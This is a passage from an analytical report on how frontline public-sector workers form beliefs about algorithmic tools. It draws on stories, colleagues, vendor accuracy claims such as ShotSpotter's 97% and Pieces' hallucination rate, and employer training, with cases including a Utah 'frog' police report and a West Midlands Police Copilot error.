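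The civil servants behaved differently. They followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and they were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname than the one with the Dutch surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal is the most plausible reason. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a gap small enough to be chance.

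Other explanations are possible. Training may have taught civil servants to resist prejudice, although studies elsewhere have found plenty of discrimination by trained officials. They may also have wanted to appear fair, particularly because the invitation came from a survey panel with links to the government. Nobody gave the same task to civil servants before the scandal, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the news from the effect of being a civil servant.

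The comparison with the 498 is also inconclusive. People who follow news about government algorithms may have been warier of them from the start. 498 people are also too few to reliably reveal a difference of two or three percentage points when fewer than one person in ten follows the score.

Civil servants also treated the teacher with the Moroccan surname more leniently when the score came from consultants, with 7.1% dismissing her compared with 10.7% for the teacher with the Dutch surname. If the scandal was responsible, it made people suspicious of algorithms and also more careful about discrimination, whether the advice came from software or from people.

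The scandal was no evidence that the teachers' scores were inaccurate, because it involved software that selected benefits claims, and the scores were invented for the experiment. A civil servant could still learn from the scandal that a score may treat somebody's background as a sign of risk, and ask whether the next tool does the same. Another might conclude that algorithms are no good. Both would probably have ignored the score, and the results would not distinguish them because they recorded only which teacher each participant dismissed. The experiment also took place within weeks of the government's resignation, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc do not know how long the effect lasted.

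### What colleagues share and what they hide

Some workers have the job of interpreting a tool for their colleagues, as Dutch police intelligence officers have done with software's crime predictions. The Jacksonville sergeant allegedly did something similar when he reduced a search result to a "93% match". Unlike viewers of a television report, people who receive such an interpretation can ask questions, but they have to know what to ask. They also inherit the interpreter's mistakes and omissions.

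Most of what colleagues tell each other is less formal. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. The interviewees worked in fields such as law, software, marketing and research, so they are not frontline workers in the sense used here, but their accounts show how knowledge of a tool can spread, or fail to spread, through a workplace.

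Colleagues taught each other a good deal. A software engineer had never thought of asking his AI assistant to write unit tests (small checks on pieces of code) until the idea came up in a team meeting. A copywriter pointed out that several people who try a tool and compare notes will find its weaknesses faster than one person working alone. Before relying on an answer from AI, an accountant checked it with colleagues.

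Yet many of the same people concealed their own use. A trainee solicitor kept quiet in front of older colleagues because she thought they would ask why she wasn't using books. A cybersecurity engineer didn't want to admit to using AI while her employer's policy was still in draft, and suspected that everyone around her was doing the same. Others took some pride in editing a text until it no longer looked like AI's work, which seemed to confirm their own expertise. Some said nothing because they thought nobody would be interested.

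One man used an AI tool to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and did not tell her how he had done it. "She thought I was a genius," he said. She credited the fix to his skill and did not learn that the tool could have fixed her next formula as well.

Xia and colleagues conclude that hiding AI use gives people fewer chances to learn from each other. Hiding it probably also distorts what they do learn. If a worker corrects the mistakes in an AI draft, her colleagues see a good document and don't hear about the mistakes. They are more likely to hear about an error when somebody fails to correct it, or when it is funny.

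This matters more for some frontline tools than for others. An Allegheny screener could hardly hide that she had run the score, because the county required it and her colleagues could overhear her cases. Generated text is easier to hide. Draft One, Axon's report-writing software, adds a statement by default that the officer used it, but a police department can turn this off. The software also does not keep its original draft, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). Once an officer has corrected a report, his sergeant and colleagues cannot see what was wrong with the draft, and the department loses its best evidence of how often the drafts contain errors.

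### From one case to a general belief

Even an accurate story can mislead if listeners draw too much from it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect* (2024) looks at how people generalise about language models, the software behind chatbots and report writers. The study found that a model's performance on one question changes what people expect of it on others in predictable ways. It also found that, when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to give it.

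An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an old report writer produces a correct draft after 97% of quiet traffic stops but only 70% of noisy domestic disputes. Officers know it is weak, so they use it only for traffic stops and write the other reports themselves. Its replacement produces a correct draft after 99% of traffic stops and 85% of disputes. The officers hear how well it handled one complicated case and begin to use it for everything. In 100 reports of each type, the new software gets 184 out of 200 right, so the share of faulty drafts rises from 3% to 8% even though it is better than the old software at both types.

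Several of the health workers who watched the pneumonia video in 2020 similarly assumed that an app able to recognise pneumonia must recognise other diseases too, and one expected it to solve every problem. Software built for one illness may be unable to recognise another, but the assumption is reasonable when applied to people, since a doctor who can diagnose pneumonia can usually diagnose diarrhoea too.

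A story may also make people less critical of advice. Sehgal and colleagues describe an experiment in which health workers in India read chatbot messages, some of which presented health information as a narrative. The workers preferred these messages, but in ambiguous cases the narratives led them to rely on the chatbot uncritically.

People also generalise from failures. *Algorithm aversion* means avoiding a tool after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. The term covers only errors people have seen themselves. Hearing about an error may have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if the story is exaggerated as it is retold. The experiment with Dutch civil servants cannot show that the news made them averse to algorithms. Ignoring the algorithm would count as aversion only if its score was a better guide than the written evaluation, and the experiment had no right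 answer about which teacher should be let go.

How far should one story of failure change a worker's mind? That depends on how many chances the tool had to fail. If *p* is the probability of a certain kind of error in any one report, and *n* is the number of reports, then, treating the reports as independent:

chance of at least one such error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a particular error occurs once in 10,000 reports produced with AI, a squad that has produced 100 such reports has about a 1% chance of having had the error. If it occurs once in 100, the chance is about 63%. So an officer who hears that it happened in her own squad has good reason to suspect the higher rate.

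If the story could have come from any of hundreds of departments, which have produced 100,000 reports between them, at least one error is almost certain at either rate. The officer learns that the error is possible, but hardly anything about how common it is. She should take the story much more seriously if it comes from her own squad, so she needs to know where it happened.

### The officer who turned into a frog

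In late October 2025, Parker Sever, the police chief of Heber City, Utah, told his city council about an AI-written police report in which an officer turned into a frog. According to The Park Record, Sever had heard about it from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, also in Utah. Sever said he had read the report and thought it looked like an officer's work until he reached the frog and a magic book that granted wishes. He said a television had been showing something like "Harry Potter" in the background, and the software had included the sound in its account of the incident. KSL's *AI revolution* reports that West Jordan's police were using AI to help with paperwork.

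A different version appeared in FOX 13 News' *Ribbit ribbit! Artificial Intelligence programs used by Heber City police claim officer*, which Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making* dates to 19 December. In that version, the officer belonged to the Heber City police, the incident took place that month and the software was Draft One. Keel, a Heber City sergeant, told FOX 13 that the film was "The Princess and the Frog". Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated this version to a larger audience in January.

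The two accounts cannot describe the same event, because Sever told his story in October, before Heber City began its trial of Draft One and a rival product, Code Four. Each department may have had its own frog incident, but it seems likelier that people retelling a West Jordan story changed its setting to Heber City. Sever may also have misremembered the film, since "The Princess and the Frog" would explain the frog better. Both articles rely on what police officers said, and neither reproduces the police report, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

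The most useful part is the cause, which is the same in both versions. Sound from a television in the room can end up in the draft. Any officer who uses Draft One can sensibly read the draft more carefully when a television or radio was on.

The story is a poor guide to how often drafts are wrong and which mistakes matter. Hardly anyone would sign a report that contained a frog, but a line of film dialogue that sounded like a threat from the suspect would be much easier to miss, especially for an officer who has learned to look for absurd errors. Colleagues would also find that mistake less entertaining to hear about. If officers in Heber City believe the frog incident happened in their own department, when it happened in West Jordan, they will count it as an error in one of their own few reports and probably overestimate how often such errors occur.

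Flattering stories about the software spread in Heber City too. Sever told The Park Record about a sergeant, "not a big tech guy", who took eight minutes to finish a report that would normally have taken an hour. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), he described an hour's work taking about ten minutes. An officer who hears these stories learns that the software is fast, but not whether the eight-minute report was accurate.

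Chief Sever told The Park Record that he had not known about a Draft One setting that inserts obvious errors into every draft, so that officers must read the text and remove them before they can continue. The Summit County Sheriff's Office, which tried Draft One for 90 days, considered the setting essential. It found that the extra checking reduced the time saved, and it decided not to keep the software.

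Sergeant Keel told FOX 13 News that the frog was how his department "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports." That may be true, but neither local article gives a count of corrections before and after. Heber City's police were still using AI to write reports in May 2026. Very little research on frontline workers links a story they heard to a later decision. To do this, researchers would have to record what workers had heard about a tool before they used it, then follow what each did with its output in real cases. The Dutch experiments come closest, but they involved an imaginary choice between three teachers.

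## What vendors say

Vendors' brochures often give an error rate for a tool, which stories about it seldom do. A vendor that sells a hospital an alert system may describe it as "90% accurate", and the nurse who answers the alerts may hear that figure from her manager. The figure can be true and still leave her badly mistaken about what an alert means.

### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Suppose the software is meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 20 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have it, a base rate of 2%. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. If both are 90%, the tool flags 18 of the 20 patients with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without it. The nurse therefore gets 116 alerts, of which 18, or about 16%, are correct.

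The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With sensitivity and specificity fixed at 90%, the result depends entirely on how common sepsis is among the patients.

| Patients with sepsis, per 1,000 | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | about 15% |
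| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Only on a ward where half the patients have sepsis does "90% accurate" mean what the nurse probably took it to mean.

The vendor has not lied to her. The tool is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, because it flags 18 of the ill ones and does not flag 882 of the others. But a tool that never raised an alert would be right about 980 of them, so a buyer who went by this measure alone would choose that tool instead.

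A nurse who expects nine in ten sepsis alerts to be right, and finds that more than eight in ten are wrong, may decide that the tool is broken and start to ignore its alerts. They are still useful, because a patient's estimated chance of sepsis rises from 2% to about 15% after an alert.

The share of alerts that are right also depends on the tool's threshold. Suppose the hospital raises it so that the tool wrongly flags only 20 patients but catches only 14 of the 20 who are ill. About 41% of alerts are then right, but the tool misses six ill patients instead of two. If a brochure quoted the sensitivity at a low threshold and the specificity at a high one, no hospital could get both figures at once.

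The cases a vendor tests its tool on may also differ from those the worker sees. *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI* (Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues, 2024) reviews 25 studies of AI tools in everyday clinical use. In one, Thai clinics used software to examine photographs of diabetic patients' eyes. The software needed better images than the nurses could routinely take, and it could not grade some blurred ones that a nurse could still read. This caused frustration and extra work that a high score on good photographs would not have predicted.

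Someone also has to decide which outputs were errors. A hospital can often check against a later diagnosis, but it is much harder to establish whether a bang in the street at night was a gunshot.

### ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter, the gunfire detection system that divided the North Carolina officers, uses acoustic sensors placed around a city. Software discards sounds that are clearly not gunshots and works out where the others came from. Employees of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listen to the recordings and decide, ideally within 60 seconds, whether to alert the police.

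SoundThinking claims 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, supports both figures. It reports 97.63% accuracy and a 0.36% false positive rate for 2022. The company sent 270,367 alerts that year, so this rate would mean fewer than 1,000 false alarms.

Edgeworth based the 97% figure on errors that police customers had reported to SoundThinking and that SoundThinking had then reviewed. It did not investigate whether anyone had fired a gun. If an officer finds an empty street and drives away without reporting an error, the alert counts as correct. The computer scientists Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) raised this objection, arguing that customers' error reports are no replacement for rigorous testing.

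Edgeworth checked whether customers' reporting habits affected the accuracy figure. In one test it removed the customers that reported the fewest potential errors, and in another it assumed that they had reported as many as the customer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy fell by less than 1% each time. A few police departments that report few errors are therefore unlikely to explain the high figure, but these tests can't detect a kind of error that hardly any department reports.

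New York's contract contains a different number. In a letter to the city's comptroller, who audits public spending, SoundThinking (2024) described its obligation there as "a 90% accuracy rate". The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published that June, gives the formula:

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed)

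This score counts only missed shootings as errors. A false alarm raises the score because it counts as an alert sent. In Manhattan in February 2022, SoundThinking sent 105 alerts, while its sensors failed to detect 25 shootings and its review process dismissed another five. That gave a score of 78%. If the company had also sent 165 alerts about fireworks, it would have scored 90% and met its target. The comptroller's office later called this an incentive to over-report.

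An older guarantee, of 80%, was even less connected to testing. In a San Francisco criminal case, a company employee testified that the sales and marketing department, not the engineers, had come up with the figure, according to a newspaper account in the AI Incident Database.

According to the New York auditors, police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), classed 47 as unfounded (5%), and could not determine whether the remaining 771 (82%) were shootings. Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert.

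SoundThinking replied that shots may have been fired even when police find no evidence of them. Revolvers keep their spent casings, people who fire from cars often drive off with theirs, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company attached recordings from alerts that the police had never confirmed and argued that anyone could hear the shots. The police department also objected that later investigation might confirm more of the alerts, but it did not keep records that would show how many.

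They have a point, and the New York City Comptroller overstated the audit's findings. His office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) quotes him as saying that the system sent officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. But for most of the alerts in that 87%, nobody could determine whether the sound was gunfire.

But the 47 unfounded alerts are also a problem for SoundThinking's figure. They make up 5% of the month's alerts, ten times the advertised false positive rate, even without counting any unconfirmed alerts. If the police correctly classified the alerts they could settle, between 13% and 95% of the month's alerts were real gunfire, and neither side could have given an officer responding to the next alert a narrower range.

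Chicago's records have similar gaps. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for only 41,830 of them. They recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556, which is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The deputy inspector general stressed that her office had studied the system's value to the police rather than its technical accuracy.

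SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself "digital evidence" of gunfire. A recording can be evidence, but if an alert counts as proof of its own accuracy, no alert can be wrong. The company also argues that officers would have stopped relying on the system if it kept sending them on dead-end calls. But Chicago's dispatchers sent officers to all 50,176 alerts, whatever the officers thought of them, so their continued reliance doesn't show that they trusted the system.

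Alerts also shaped what Chicago officers believed about places. The inspector general found reports in which officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or frisking someone. That reasoning is sound only if most of the alerts are gunfire and officers can compare the area with others. The system could not provide that comparison for the whole city because it operated only on the South and West sides, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026).

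Neither dispute has settled how accurate ShotSpotter is. New York's comptroller returned the contract renewal in February 2025 over procedural flaws, and said the audit had played no part. Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a renewal worth about $21.8 million. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, but in November 2026 nearly 72% of its voters asked for a replacement. On 18 November the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026).

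### Pieces and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records. Its advertising promised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement that the software generates. The two limits are equal, so they don't help a nurse work out how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one.

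She would also need to know whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or something else. The company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If one summary in 100,000 had a severe error, 54 of 5.4 million summaries would be faulty. If the rate were one severe error per 100,000 sentences, and each summary had 20 sentences, there would be about 1,080 errors.

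A rate this low takes an enormous amount of checking to establish. Suppose the true rate is exactly one in 100,000. The chance of finding no errors in 300,000 outputs is then:

(1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

To be 95% confident of beating the advertised rate of severe errors, a company would need about 300,000 outputs in a row without one, and someone competent would have to compare each output with the patient's record.

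The Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals used the company's software. The state considered the advertised rate "likely inaccurate", but the case settled, so no court ruled on whether it was.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing". It maintains that it stated its hallucination rate accurately and pointed out that it had paid no financial settlement. Under its agreement with the Texas attorney general, the company must explain clearly what its advertised metrics mean, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead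 have an outside auditor substantiate the metrics. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

Kelley Drye also quotes the company's promise that its software drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". A nurse who believed both the promise and the error rate would see little reason to read a draft closely.

### Scanners and face recognition

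The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought two cases about AI security products in late 2024, one of them against Evolv, which sells scanners meant to detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners did both, and that they had missed weapons in schools while flagging items such as laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, someone carried a seven-inch knife through one of the scanners into a school and used it to stab a student.

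The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and said the inquiry concerned its past marketing language, not the usefulness of its system. But a guard beside a scanner may have no other description of the system than that marketing language. If she believes the scanner ignores laptops, she will treat a flagged bag as more suspicious than it is. She will also not check a bag that passes if she believes the scanner finds all weapons.

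The other case concerned IntelliVision, which advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for the claim about bias and had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images. IntelliVision settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC made its order final in January 2025.

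Vendors sometimes give buyers both a high accuracy figure and a disclaimer. In 2019, Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to American police, circulated a report that rated its software 100% accurate. The test used photographs of 834 American legislators, whose faces are widely available online. A dim picture of a computer screen, like the one in Robert Dillon's case, is much harder to match. In its terms for police users, the company gave no guarantee of accuracy and told officers to verify any identification by other means. Clearview has since pointed to good results in federal tests, which are stronger evidence than its own test. But investigators are less likely to see the disclaimer than the accuracy figure, even though they need it more.

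### From the vendor to the worker

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local agencies, has tried to get better information from vendors with a form called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open questions about how a system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

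Vendors were best at describing what their products were for. Twenty-one of the 39 forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. One vendor that did give numbers reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city could not tell from this which questions the vendor had asked the system or who had judged the answers. None of the reported evaluations used public data, so nobody outside the companies could repeat them.

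Another vendor answered the question about performance with a 70 to 90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report. That could matter a great deal to an overworked department but, like the eight-minute report in Heber City, it doesn't show how many mistakes the worker will have to find.

The vendors had reasons for being vague other than hiding a bad product. Several worried that a competitor could obtain their answers through public records laws. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used. Some saw the form as advertising, since the coalition publishes many of the answers in a searchable registry. Not every buyer wanted technical detail, either. One city finance specialist cared only about how a product would solve the problem. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation with the vendor.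 The agency staff they interviewed came mostly from IT, procurement, privacy and management, so few of the people who would have to act on the output took part in that conversation.

Managers who repeat a vendor's claims to workers may not have been able to check them either. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three American agencies, mostly leaders and developers but also two frontline workers. Participants complained that procurement contracts discouraged private companies from being open about how they had built and evaluated their tools. Leaders and developers who favoured a new tool still described trying to "convince" frontline workers of its value, and they tended to misunderstand why those workers had doubts. When a caseworker asks how often a tool is wrong, a manager may therefore mistake the question for general resistance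 to AI.

Hospitals sometimes learn what a vendor's description meant only after buying the tool. Ayorinde and colleagues quote a participant in a study of sepsis software who said of the vendor, "they were selling it as a predictive model". In practice, the tool flagged patients who already met the criteria for severe sepsis. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, the study's interviewees were 21 hospital leaders who had helped introduce such software at 15 American medical centres. The complaint is therefore one leader's impression of one tool, not a count of late alerts by the nurses who received them.

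Sensitivity and specificity leave out whether a sepsis alert came before clinicians had recognized the illness. If a vendor counts an alert as a success whenever the patient turns out to have sepsis, the tool gets full credit even when a nurse had called the doctor an hour earlier. A buyer who wants a prediction has to ask how long before the diagnosis the alert came and how many of the patients were already receiving treatment.

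### When people hear the wrong figure

*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation* (Barg-Walkow and Rogers, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments on how long a wrong reliability figure affects people once they start using a tool. Participants did two tasks at once with help from an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told one group that the aid was 90% reliable, another that it was 75% reliable and a third that it was 60% reliable. One experiment lasted two days and the other four.

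At first, each group expected roughly the reliability the researchers had stated. After the first day, the estimates of people told 90% no longer differed detectably from the true 75%. People told 60% were still underestimating the aid when each experiment ended after four days.

The stated figure made little difference to how the three groups used the aid, and their use of it stayed level or increased as they gained experience. People can evidently disagree about how reliable a tool is and still use it in the same way, at least when their estimates differ by 15 percentage points and a mistake harms nobody.

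The participants could correct their belief in the 90% figure only because the task gave them enough evidence of the aid's mistakes. A nurse may get similar evidence about a sepsis alert, since she can often find out whether the patient became ill. A New York officer who finds no casings and no witnesses does not learn whether the alert was false, so even many more such calls may not correct a belief in the 97% figure. Nor would those calls correct the belief of a colleague who had heard that the system was wrong 87% of the time.

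## What employers teach

Employers can teach workers things about a tool that they would never learn from daily use. For example, a New York police officer who can't tell whether the last ShotSpotter alert was gunfire could learn from his department that police confirm or rule out only a small share of alerts. Such training seems to be uncommon.

"Training" can mean three different kinds of lesson. Suppose a hospital introduces a sepsis alert. *Operating instruction* teaches a nurse where the alert appears and how to record her response. *Rules* tell her what she must and may not do, such as seeing the patient within 15 minutes and giving a reason if she dismisses the alert. *Failure training* teaches her when the tool is likely to be wrong. She might learn that it often flags patients who have just had surgery, because their hearts beat faster for reasons other than sepsis. A nurse who has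 been taught only how to operate the tool and which rules to follow can do everything her manager checks and still have no reason to doubt one alert more than another.

The most detailed evidence about the training workers receive comes from child protection. Allegheny's screeners had learned how to run the tool but little else about it. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes how researchers then began designing training materials with the workers, who would help decide what the training should teach and how to measure whether they had learned it.

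The gap can arise without Allegheny's secrecy. For *Sibyl* (2021), researchers watched 19 child-welfare specialists, in three teams, use a similar score from 1 to 20 in a simulated session. Each team decided seven to nine cases, discussing each for five to ten minutes as it would at work. The specialists understood very well what a screening decision could do to a family, but participants complained that they didn't know "enough of what the score means to know how to accurately use it", and some worried that the model might discourage critical thinking.

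Employers seem to give workers rules more often. In the Colorado field experiment reported in *Better Together?*, child-protection workers learned through examples not to base decisions on the tool alone. Jacksonville Beach's police had a written policy that face recognition results were only leads. Both rules are sensible and require workers to use judgement, but neither helps them tell which scores or matches to doubt.

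### Use, adoption and guidance in ten countries

Those examples come from a few American workplaces. The survey by Esnaashari and colleagues covers many more, although its questions were about guidance, not training as such. Public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries answered it online in March 2025. Of the 3,362 respondents, about 63% had frontline roles.

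Seventy-four per cent had used AI at work, and 68% had used generative AI, such as ChatGPT. Far fewer said that their organisation had adopted AI: just over half in South Africa, 36% in the UK, 32% in the United States and 19% in the EU. For the professions closest to the subject, each cell in the table gives the share of workers who had used AI, followed by the share who said their organisation had adopted it.

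| Profession | UK | EU | South Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and public health | 58% / 33% | 66% / 12% | 88% / 59% | 75% / 38% |
| Public safety and security | 59% / 37% | 69% / 19% | 76% / 29% | 59% / 27% |
| Social welfare and housing | 54% / 43% | 40% / 10% | 86% / 64% | 45% / 20% |

An employer that has not adopted a tool is unlikely to teach anyone to use it, so the gap between the two numbers is a rough guide to how many people are teaching themselves. However, workers may not know what their organisation has adopted, and some cells are tiny. Only about 23 of the EU respondents worked in social welfare and housing, so the 10% in that cell is about two people.

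More than half of all respondents thought there was not enough guidance on using AI. The share was 65% in the UK, 55% in the United States and 47% in South Africa. Esnaashari and colleagues also asked respondents which of a list of guidelines they had heard of. In every profession except technology, more than half of the workers knew of none. Frontline workers knew of fewer than other staff did, though Esnaashari and colleagues give no figure for the difference. Frontline workers were still at least as likely to use AI. For generative AI, 71% of them reported using it, compared with 64% of other staff, which Esnaashari and colleagues call a real difference in one place and not a significant one in another. For decision-support AI, the figures were 39% and 32%.

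The questions about guidelines are a weak test of what workers know. Only 8% of British respondents had heard of the government's framework for generative AI, published 14 months earlier, but about four in five of those surveyed in Britain worked outside central government, and a hospital nurse has little reason to read such a document. Some people probably also ticked names they did not know, since 9% of Americans said they knew of the British framework and 8% said they knew of the American bill on the list. A nurse could also know every framework by name and still not know which patients a sepsis alert tends to get wrong.

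Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the respondents may well be more comfortable with technology than their coworkers. The questionnaire was in English even in Poland and Spain. A third of the respondents worked in education, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. The definitions of AI printed in the study all describe health care, which could have confused respondents in other fields, such as police officers. The survey is good evidence that many public employees use AI without feeling properly guided, but it is not a reliable measure of the exact share. Because most of the use was for emails and documents, the survey also offers little evidence about the training of people who work with risk scores or face recognition.

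Esnaashari and colleagues suggest that guidance should reach staff through supervisors, who use AI more than other workers and know more of the rules. This depends on supervisors knowing how their staff use AI.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli team, in Birmingham. The city's safety advisory group, a council body that advises on safety at sports grounds, decided on 16 October that no away fans should attend. West Midlands Police had recommended this. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the force to set out its intelligence in writing for another meeting on 24 October.

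The written report stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told both the police inspectorate and a committee of MPs that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Somebody else at the force told inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary.

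Guildford then corrected his evidence, more than two months after the report. In a letter to the MPs, quoted by the newspaper The JC, he wrote that he had learned that Copilot had been used, and that he and an assistant chief constable had understood the origin of the match differently until that Friday afternoon.

The invented match appeared in writing eight days after the decision to exclude the fans, and Cooke found that the police had not mentioned it in their oral briefing on 16 October. It could still have mattered, because the chair wanted to use the written report to consider the whole question afresh. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) contains a more serious finding. The MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The force's view of events in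 Amsterdam had been the "tipping point" for its recommendation, and senior officers repeated inaccurate claims about those events to the advisory group and to Parliament.

Teaching staff to operate Copilot would not have helped, since whoever typed the query could evidently use it already. Rules might have helped. The force had an intelligence department to validate such material, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents had never passed through it. The MPs concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". Training on how chatbots fail would have added a reason to check this particular sentence against a list of fixtures, which would have exposed the error in a minute. A chatbot can answer a question about a team's last match with a plausible opponent, competition and date, whether or not the match took place, and these details make the answer look copied from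 a record.

Software training would not have solved the whole problem. Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The force's report also said that 5,000 Dutch police were deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had used 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Officers looking for signs of trouble had little inclination to question a claim that supported their view, whether it came from a person or from software.

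Guildford retired in January 2026. The JC reported that his temporary successor suspended Copilot "until further notice" and promised "bespoke training", and that the force referred a senior officer and a staff member to the police watchdog, the IOPC, over the use of AI. In August, the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member in connection with the ban. It had not announced any findings against them.

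A suspension stops staff from using the tool on the force's computers, but they can still use it on their phones. Ranalli (2026), a former American police chief, argues that bans on AI are unlikely to work for this reason, and that agencies should teach staff what the tools can and cannot do. He works for Lexipol, which sells policies to police departments, so the advice suits his employer. He also makes the less self-serving point that programmers quickly find out when their code does not run, while a police document can sit in a file for years until someone reads it for a lawsuit. The West Midlands error surfaced within months only because a national newspaper, inspectors and MPs were all examining the same football match.

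### Practice at disagreeing with a score

Failure training is harder to design for a child-protection score than for a football fixture, which can be checked against a right answer. In most experiments on AI advice, researchers judge a participant's reliance by comparing each decision with a known answer, such as whether a scan showed a tumour. Hotline screeners have no such answer. Suppose the model gives a family a high score, the screener sends an investigator, and the visit leads to help that keeps the family together. The high score would count as a mistake because the model predicts removal and the child stayed home, but the decision to investigate was a good one.

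*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a different standard, *critical use*, which means weighing an AI prediction against knowledge that the worker has and the model does not. The standard concerns how someone reaches a decision, so a researcher can study it without knowing what later happened to the child. If two screeners open an investigation after seeing a score of 17, one because 17 looks high and the other after also considering what the caller said, only the second is using the tool critically.

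A randomised online experiment that simulated child maltreatment screening tested whether practice could teach this. Participants who were new to the work could practise making decisions with the AI's help. They saw cases much faster than a working screener would, and their mistakes could not harm a real family. Because participants were randomly assigned to different versions of the experiment, differences between the groups are unlikely to come from differences in initial skill.

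With practice, the novices' pattern of disagreement with the AI came to resemble that of experienced workers. This means they disagreed in similar kinds of cases, which is a stronger result than a matching rate of disagreement. A novice could match the rate by rejecting scores at random or by becoming more suspicious of everything.

The participants' written reasons suggest that they used the narrative of each case, which was not part of the model's input, to decide when to rely on its prediction. For example, a family with hardly any records might get a low score even though the caller describes fresh burns on a child's arm. The score may summarize the records fairly and still be a bad guide to this call. A worker can learn to notice such cases without knowing the model's weights, as long as she knows that what the caller says does not affect the score.

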